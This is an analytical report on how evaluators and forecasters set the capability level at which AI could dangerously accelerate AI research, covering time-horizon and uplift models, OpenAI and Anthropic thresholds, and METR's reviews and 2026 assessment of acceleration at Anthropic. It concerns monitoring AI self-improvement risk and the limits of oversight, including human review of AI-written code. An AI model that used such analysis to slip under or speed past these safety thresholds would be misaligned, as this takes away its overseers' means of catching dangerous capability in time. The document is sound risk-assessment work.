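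Both medians are also sensitive to guesses about extreme cases. Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions, in which the median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. Lifland's interval of one month to 1,200 years therefore has a median of ten years. If Lifland had put the upper end at 120 years, the median would have been just over three years.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December successor to this forecast, kept the horizon parameter and described its value as a guess. Its new milestone was an Automated Coder, able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used a median horizon of three years at 80% reliability but wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then cut the three years to one because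 Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Seeing what a model with a known horizon can do is evidence about how much longer the horizon needs to be. But no rule converts "impressive" into a number of years, and another forecaster with the same impression could have chosen two years or six months.

Forecasters predicting a date can tolerate this much uncertainty better than evaluators can. Lifland's median is 83 times Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.4 doublings. At Lifland and Jurkovic's starting estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach Lifland's level 29 months after Jurkovic's if the pace stayed constant. They also considered a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from the 15-minute 80% horizon of March 2025, the gap would then be only about eight months. But the two medians give an evaluator very different answers about whether today's model is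 below the requirement.

### Uplift in place of hours

AI Futures Project wrote in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to set the requirement, based on the leading AI company's revenue and on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

The uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The project's full model implies a required uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months.

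Stating the requirement as uplift makes it much less contentious, but moves most of the uncertainty to the measurement of current models. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 adds 23 months to the forecast.

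AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that its estimates based on horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified uplift model.

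A simpler model that METR (2026) published in February leaves out time horizon altogether. One researcher built it in about 15 hours. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its author objected that one assumption about horizon growth could move the larger model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model tracks f, the fraction of research tasks that AI can automate. Humans do the remaining tasks, and AI never becomes the bottleneck, so

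uplift = 1/(1 − f)

The author put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. f rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The parameter v sets the curve's steepness. In most simulations, f reaches 0.99 by the early to middle 2030s, with a median in 2032.

This model still contains a capability requirement, in different units. A tenfold uplift, METR's criterion for dangerous acceleration, requires 90% automation (f = 0.9). On the model's curve, going from 50% to 90% automation requires 9^(1/v) times as much effective compute. The author put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiple is between 27 and about 10,000. METR calls these parameter values "basically educated guesses". Repeated studies of uplift could narrow them down while f is still low, which is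 an advantage over the horizon parameter.

### Asking forecasters

One way to avoid relying on a single person's guess is to collect several. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They estimated the probability that AI progress would at least triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

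The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed either group's forecasts little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

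METR saw partial support here for the idea that longer horizons predict research automation, but nearly all of it comes from the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts hardly changed, and both groups thought a tripling by 2029 unlikely even if AI could solve month-long projects. But the experts considered a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The survey is therefore weak evidence that rapid acceleration begins at a one-month horizon, though the 2029 deadline may have kept the probabilities down.

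With 18 participants, one or two people can shift a median. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants' explanations suggested they had understood the terms differently. METR calls the results only suggestive. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme societal events, such as energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

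Other surveys forecast when AI will reach a given time horizon but do not estimate the horizon these risks require. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks.

### Simulating work with stronger models

METR has also used role-play. Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour game in which one manager and two researchers from METR kept their real jobs and priorities but pretended to have much better AI. The imaginary agents had a 50% time horizon of 200 hours and an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on tasks about as messy as METR's own. They ran twice as fast as the fastest version of Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote as well as a new METR employee who had the relevant context. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026,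 with time horizons of about 12 hours.

Each turn covered half a working day. The players typed their own actions and their agents' instructions into a shared spreadsheet, and Kwa, as referee, decided how well the agents did on hard-to-verify work. After two simulated days, most players thought they had done one to two weeks of work, an uplift of three to five times over February 2026.

Kwa turned the lower estimate into a rough rule. If 17 times the horizon gives three times the output, then

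speed-up = (H/12)^0.39

where H is the horizon in hours. The same calculation with a fivefold speed-up gives an exponent of 0.57. Kwa did not use the rule to derive a capability requirement, but one can. A tenfold speed-up over February 2026 would need about 4,400 hours with the first exponent and 700 with the second. METR's criterion compares researchers with colleagues who have no AI at all. If the agents of February 2026 had already doubled output, only a further fivefold gain would be needed, and 200 hours could be enough. One short game is thus compatible with requirements that differ by a factor of 22.

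The same rule gives some support to METR's lower bound. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would raise output by 22% to 34% above its February 2026 level. Even if existing agents had already doubled output by then, the total increase would be well below tenfold.

The players' estimates may have been too optimistic, as Kwa warned, and uplift would vary between teams. The players were also doing evaluation work, and Kwa suggested a version about AI development for a later game. Bottlenecks could make the rule fail at longer horizons. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days, in which agents work for about eight hours and the remaining time is spent on experiments, contractors and human review. Faster agents would hardly shorten such a project. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought that agents could reduce the delays by predicting reviewers' comments and experimental results,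 so that people would request reviews or run experiments only when the answer would be informative.

### Why the figures differ

The table converts working months and years into hours, at 160 hours a month and 2,000 a year.

| Author | Threat or milestone | Horizon | Reliability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Tenfold research speed-up, or rogue replication | More than 20 hours | 50% | Judgement |
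| Redwood Research, 2025 | AI research starts to speed up substantially | 160 hours | None given with the figure | Judgement |
| Jurkovic, in Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 240 hours (16 to 4,000) | 80% | Judgement, with METR's timed workers as a comparison |
| Lifland, in Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 20,000 hours (160 to 2.4 million) | 80% | Six months of real work, converted to METR's scale |
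| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 6,000 hours, later 2,000 | 80% | Judgement, revised after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR pilot, 2025 | Threefold faster AI progress | 160 hours, as a condition put to forecasters | Better than human researchers | Survey |
| Kwa | Three- to fivefold uplift at METR | 200 hours, assumed | 50% | Simulation |

Lifland and Jurkovic used the same milestone, reliability level and data, but their estimates differ by a factor of 83. Most of the gap comes from Lifland's conversion from real work to METR's tasks. Before that conversion, Lifland's figure is six months of real work, or 1,000 hours, which is about four times Jurkovic's. They therefore disagree mainly about how well METR's tasks represent real programming, which further research could settle.

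Redwood's figure is less than a tenth of Kokotajlo's lower figure, mainly because it is for an earlier milestone. AI could speed up research long before a company could dismiss all its programmers. The earlier milestone may matter more for a risk assessment.

METR's number is far below the others, but it is a lower bound and most of the others are central estimates, so it is fairer to compare it with the bottom of the forecasters' intervals. An agent's 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so METR's 20 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to about four hours at 80%. Jurkovic gave only a 10% chance that 16 hours or less would be enough, and Lifland gave the same chance to one month or less. Both forecasts are therefore consistent with METR's bound for full automation of coding, though Jurkovic's low end is only two doublings above it.

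### Figures that nobody can check

Evaluators have a good reason to rely on judgement, because a company has to decide now whether to use or release a model. If nobody states a requirement, that decision will rest on an unstated one. The more elaborate methods also involve guesswork. Critics can at least dispute a published figure, such as Lifland's conversion factor.

Experience cannot correct these figures in time to prevent harm. One working month is ten times the longest horizon that METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. Timing three people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 24,000 hours, more than nine times the human work behind the original time-horizon paper. Even then, METR would know only what the model can do, and would still be guessing how capable it must be to cause harm. If that guess were too high, a model could cause harm before there was clear evidence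 of the mistake.

An author can reduce this problem by adding predictions that would fail early if the estimate were wrong. Kwa's rule implies that each doubling of a model's time horizon raises output by about 31%, and METR could test that with repeated uplift studies well before any model reaches a horizon of 200 hours. The requirement "month-long tasks done reliably" implies nothing about weaker models, so even if it were wrong, it could stay in use until a model met it.

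## What automating AI research requires

In METR's view, speeding up researchers more than tenfold would require AI to do almost all the engineering with little supervision. Outsiders can check this with arithmetic based on METR's reasoning, and the results largely support it. The results also show that AI could greatly accelerate research while people still did part of it, which was METR's main objection to Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were safe.

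### The time it takes to check AI's code

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought the threshold would require almost fully automated engineering, with minimal oversight, because human review limits the speed-up. It estimated that reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes a researcher more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If researchers still did this review, the speed-up would stay below tenfold even if AI wrote all their code instantly.

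The qualification "at least in some areas" weakens the argument, because the limit depends on the average checking time across all the work. If checking took 20% of the writing time for a quarter of the work and 5% for the rest, the average would be 8.75% and the limit would be 11.4. METR gave no measurements of review time.

The argument also assumes that people keep checking the AI's work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that developers might give coding agents instructions and not supervise them. If reviewing code takes 15% of the time needed to write it, a company that checked a fifth of its AI-written code would spend only 3% of the original writing time on review. It would let more errors through, and some of them would slow its work later. But it might reach a tenfold speed-up with a less reliable model than a more careful company would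 need, so the capability requirement depends partly on how much risk the developer accepts.

METR also had evidence that productivity gains lag behind test scores. In its early 2025 study of experienced open-source programmers, AI agents gave little or no benefit even on short tasks, although the best agents already had time horizons of about an hour. This supports METR's caution about benchmark results, but the agents in the study were much weaker than the ones METR was projecting.

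### From automated work to overall speed-up

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for machines with several processors, gives the general relationship. Take a project that needs one unit of researchers' time, and let AI make a fraction f of the work s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

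As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), because the work that AI does not accelerate still takes the same amount of time. METR's February 2026 forecasting model uses this limit as its uplift formula.

| Share of work accelerated (f) | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
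| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up requires automating 90% of researchers' total working time, and engineering is only part of that time. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the programming), running them and analysing the results. If engineering took 60% of researchers' time, for example, automating all of it would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. Near-full automation of engineering would then be necessary but not sufficient for METR's threshold.

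Similar arithmetic connects the speed-up to reliability, a step that METR left implicit. Suppose an agent attempts every task in a project and succeeds with probability p. People spend a share r of the original working time checking the results, and they redo the failures themselves. The project then takes r + (1 − p) of its original time, so

speed-up = 1/(r + 1 − p)

METR expected agents at its 20-hour ceiling to fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. The speed-up on such tasks would therefore be less than a factor of 5 even if checking took no time, and less than a factor of 3.3 if checking took 10%. This is a good reason to accept METR's verdict for November 2025, unless agents could fix most of their failures without help.

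For a tenfold speed-up, r + 1 − p can be at most 0.1. If checking takes 5% (r = 0.05), the agent must succeed at least 95% of the time. On eight-hour tasks, 95% success corresponds to a 50% time horizon of about 108 hours if the failure rate is constant, and about 290 hours on the logistic curve that matches GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both figures are far above METR's bound of 20 hours.

If researchers can hand out the same work in one-hour pieces, the equivalent 50% horizons are instead about 14 and 36 hours, and the lower one is below METR's bound. But a researcher would have only three minutes to check each piece, and would also have to describe the task and fit the result into the whole project. METR's bound is therefore most convincing if research is hard to divide into small, separate jobs. That seems likely for much of it, though METR offered no data on this.

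### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they would do more of the tasks that AI sped up. If programming took almost no time, a team could test variations that had never been worth the effort.

Economists often model such a shift with a Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers keep spending a share f of their time on the accelerated work and get s times as much of it done, their total output rises by a factor of s^f. With half the work accelerated a hundredfold, output rises tenfold, while Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of just under two. The results differ because under Amdahl's law extra programming is worthless without more of everything else, whereas in the Cobb-Douglas model a large amount of it can make up for a shortage of ideas. Real research probably lies between the two, so the 90% figure is not a strict minimum.

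The formula also describes a single line of work, whereas one researcher can supervise several agents. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock for as long as computing power was available. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Output could have risen by much less than effort if the agents did work that people would not have bothered with or that needed a lot of checking.

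Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. Faster agents do not shorten training runs, a limit like the one Kwa expected in METR's own projects. If a project spends a fifth of its elapsed time waiting for experiments that cannot run faster, AI can make it at most five times faster, even by doing all the human work instantly.

People may also end up doing a larger share of the work. Chan and colleagues expect them to spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Faster agents would produce more code and decisions to review, and researchers with less hands-on experience might become worse at noticing errors.

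### Three quantities behind the developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own capability thresholds, at which they require precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework was under revision, but OpenAI was still using both levels in November.

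In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, developers make a strong argument that their models will not help state-backed attackers or malicious employees cause a catastrophe, and are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations if its competitors do not. Its February 2026 Risk Report used a less demanding test, which compared the model with an entry-level researcher.

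| Threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR, tenfold speed-up | Researchers work more than ten times faster than they would without AI | Uplift |
| OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher has the equivalent of a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Uplift, described by a worker's skill |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | An AI research scientist with superhuman ability | Skill |
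| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Rate of progress |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The model probably could, within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher | Skill |
| Anthropic, July 2026, substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost | Skill and cost |
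| Anthropic, July 2026, acceleration | AI capabilities advance at twice the rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Rate of progress |

An AI's ability to do a researcher's job, its effect on researchers' productivity and the field's rate of progress need not rise together, as Anthropic's February evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model met the entry-level test of replacing a junior colleague, yet their median estimate of its effect on productivity was a gain of 100%. Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, so at least one person reported an eightfold uplift, close to METR's threshold. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

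Anthropic explains in its July policy that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the output. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one and multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81.

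If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. In this example, automated research would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

The uplift needed to triple the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how efficiently extra research turns into better algorithms. If the rate is proportional to researchers' output raised to a power k, tripling the rate takes a threefold uplift when k is 1, ninefold when k is 0.5 and about 39-fold when k is 0.3. METR's tenfold criterion could therefore be stricter than Anthropic's doubling, about equal to it or much easier to meet.

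OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is more demanding. On the same assumptions, fivefold overall progress would require algorithms to improve at nine times the usual rate, which would take a ninefold uplift if k is 1 and an 81-fold uplift if k is 0.5. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post published in May 2026, argues that this threshold is too permissive compared with Anthropic's, which uses a factor of two. It also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" means. Both criticisms are fair because the threshold is supposed to trigger precautions in time, and a company could have months of very rapid progress before it confirmed the lagging indicator.

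The post proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two working months are 20 times the longest horizon that METR can reliably measure, so enforcing the proposal would require new tests. The post also complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included no external evaluation of self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does include one, by METR.

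OpenAI judged in July that no GPT-5.6 model reached High for self-improvement. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is still far from a tenfold speed-up, because giving each researcher an assistant as productive as themselves would only double labour.

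### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic's February Risk Report uses a demanding requirement, that an AI be able to fully automate the activities research needs. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from meeting it because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. On that basis, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low".

If an AI cannot do the work of junior researchers, it follows that it cannot fully automate AI research. METR mainly disputed the further inference that the risk is therefore low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR argued that AI could dramatically accelerate progress without automating all of research. For example, an AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people decide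 only the overall direction. METR thought this could still massively increase the rate of progress and bring the dangers that Anthropic had associated with full automation.

Amdahl's law shows why this objection is serious. If setting the direction takes 5% of researchers' time, automating the rest could make research up to 20 times faster. The threat then does not require full automation, so showing that a model falls short of full automation does not show that it is safe. The objection is also consistent with METR's position in November 2025, since an AI that did everything except set the direction would have almost completely automated engineering.

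OpenAI has since announced a more limited version of this arrangement, in which an "automated research intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the company had, by its own measures, reached its goal of building such an intern. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a system that could also set its own research questions.

Anthropic's recommendations in force in February covered AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and Anthropic judged that its models could do neither. It based its judgment about acceleration on an estimate that past progress had been steady. Such an estimate can help detect a speed-up that has already begun, but it may miss the effect of a newly trained model, which has had little time to change the trend.

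METR also objected that Anthropic's report, which was about research in any key field, examined only AI research, as an "early proxy" for the others. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would not come earlier in fields such as cybersecurity or biology.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had even entry-level skill. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research suite. It scored 0.613 on another, whose designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which a model could be ruled out as equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff, in which it asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement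 for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Employees gave specific reasons for doubt. They said Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They praised its "raw power" but found that it lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases and failed to revise its plans when given new information. These weaknesses concern judgement more than programming, so they are relevant to METR's example of people keeping control of the direction.

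The answers about probability were much less informative because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that option, even though a 40% risk is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not similarly question the people who had given reassuring answers. METR warned that employees might feel pressure to lower their estimates in such a conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided.

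One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not say. METR removed the criticism when it updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

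The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, an Anthropic safety level, and its introduction described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the framing and the small sample as minor problems. It considered two other problems more serious. The answers were coarse, and people have difficulty judging how AI affects their work, as METR had observed in its own productivity trials.

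METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of its internal use, which METR found helpful but insufficient. METR also relied on its own test results and on the lack of credible reports, in the months since the model's release, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this outside evidence.

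This was a reasonable basis for a verdict in May, but most of the evidence did not exist when Anthropic had to decide on the release. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence in AI research than in other fields, because AI would first automate AI research inside an AI company, where outsiders cannot see it. By the time METR finished the review, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the verdict did not cover.

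### Judgement and computing power as bottlenecks

The best reply to METR's objection is that the 5% of the work left to people might matter far more than its share of their time suggests. Choosing which experiments to run can take an hour and determine the value of a month's work. If good ideas are scarce, agents that run ten times as many experiments will mostly test worse ideas. Progress could then speed up only slightly until AI acquired research judgement, which Anthropic's employees found lacking in Opus 4.6.

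Limited computing power could have the same effect. A company that already uses all its processors cannot run ten times as many experiments just because it has ten times the research labour. It can only choose its experiments better or make each one use less computing power. In the earlier calculation, a low value of k represents this bottleneck. A tenfold uplift makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times faster if k is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times faster if k is 0.2.

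If either bottleneck is severe, dangerous acceleration requires something closer to full automation, and Anthropic's argument becomes much stronger. But Anthropic would have to show that the bottleneck exists and will last. AI could make limited computing power less of a constraint by finding bugs before an expensive run, or by designing small experiments that predict the results of large ones. Humans may also lose their advantage in research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems in some cases outperformed human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. Choosing between two ideas is easier than inventing a good one, but it is part of the same skill.

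Chan and colleagues conclude that at least some acceleration seems plausible, though bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen it. They add that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about how well AI generates ideas or sets priorities. They propose that companies record how researchers divide their time, how they distribute computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. The time records would show how much work, including review, AI had left to people. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and its spending on research inputs, which could reveal acceleration while people were still directing the work.

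## Acceleration without full automation: the evidence from Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal Anthropic records of the kind METR had recommended in May. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. The review is the most direct test so far of whether AI must fully automate research before it can substantially accelerate that research.

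### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, along with forecasts of a future model's results, and supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

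METR's main conclusion is that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the uncertainty high and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the central judgement. METR is uncertain how far progress on these tasks carries over to messier work, including much of research.

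### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The evidence that outsiders can follow best is a benchmark index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

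METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores had risen by 15 points a year and then by 28.5. By that estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress on this index in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

The confidence interval reflects only one way of analysing the data. Under the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

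One such choice is whether to count unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Suppose the normal gain is 15 points a year and one model adds 8 extra points. That year's gain is 23 points, an apparent acceleration of about 1.5, but the next year's gain is 15 again. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores rule out such a one-time jump. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores on this, the most important question here.

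When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations, only the first of which weakens the case for a doubling. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide to its real progress.

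Some of the acceleration could also come from new training methods that people invented. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, early in METR's baseline period. Reasoning models should therefore have raised the baseline rate too, so their arrival does not easily explain a further doubling after October 2025. Later improvements in how companies train them might explain it.

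METR adds two doubts. The historical rate may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming more saturated, so the slope depends more and more on a shrinking number of questions that still distinguish the best models.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution equals 80% of the old pace. Without it, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

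METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Other possible causes include more staff and better ideas from people, and the published text does not show how METR ruled these out or weighed them. Cotra (2026) states in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

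Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, with the stated aim of withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR's table of the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The loss of the bottleneck analysis matters particularly because METR concluded that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's best defence of a full-automation requirement would depend on two obstacles, scarce computing power and human judgement, and readers cannot see how METR assessed either.

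Seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Bot Mutiny also reports three facts relevant to METR's independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

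Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the confidential evidence seems to have changed their minds. This is some reason to trust METR's judgement, because it suggests the evidence was strong, but it is no substitute for seeing the evidence.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July and introduces an updated threshold for automated AI research, which applies when progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of that automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security side of the report, finds that Anthropic held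 this rating with noticeably less conviction than in February, because the best task-based evaluations had saturated. Anthropic could no longer use such tests to show that its models lacked the relevant ability, so its argument relied more on the measured rate of progress.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

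METR is right about this. If Anthropic's estimate were about as uncertain as METR's later one, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a central value of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance but not make it negligible. The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but left out that the company considered the opposite plausible. Readers needed to know this because Anthropic had set its own threshold at exactly two.

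In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold at that time. These judgments are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, to leave time for precautions.

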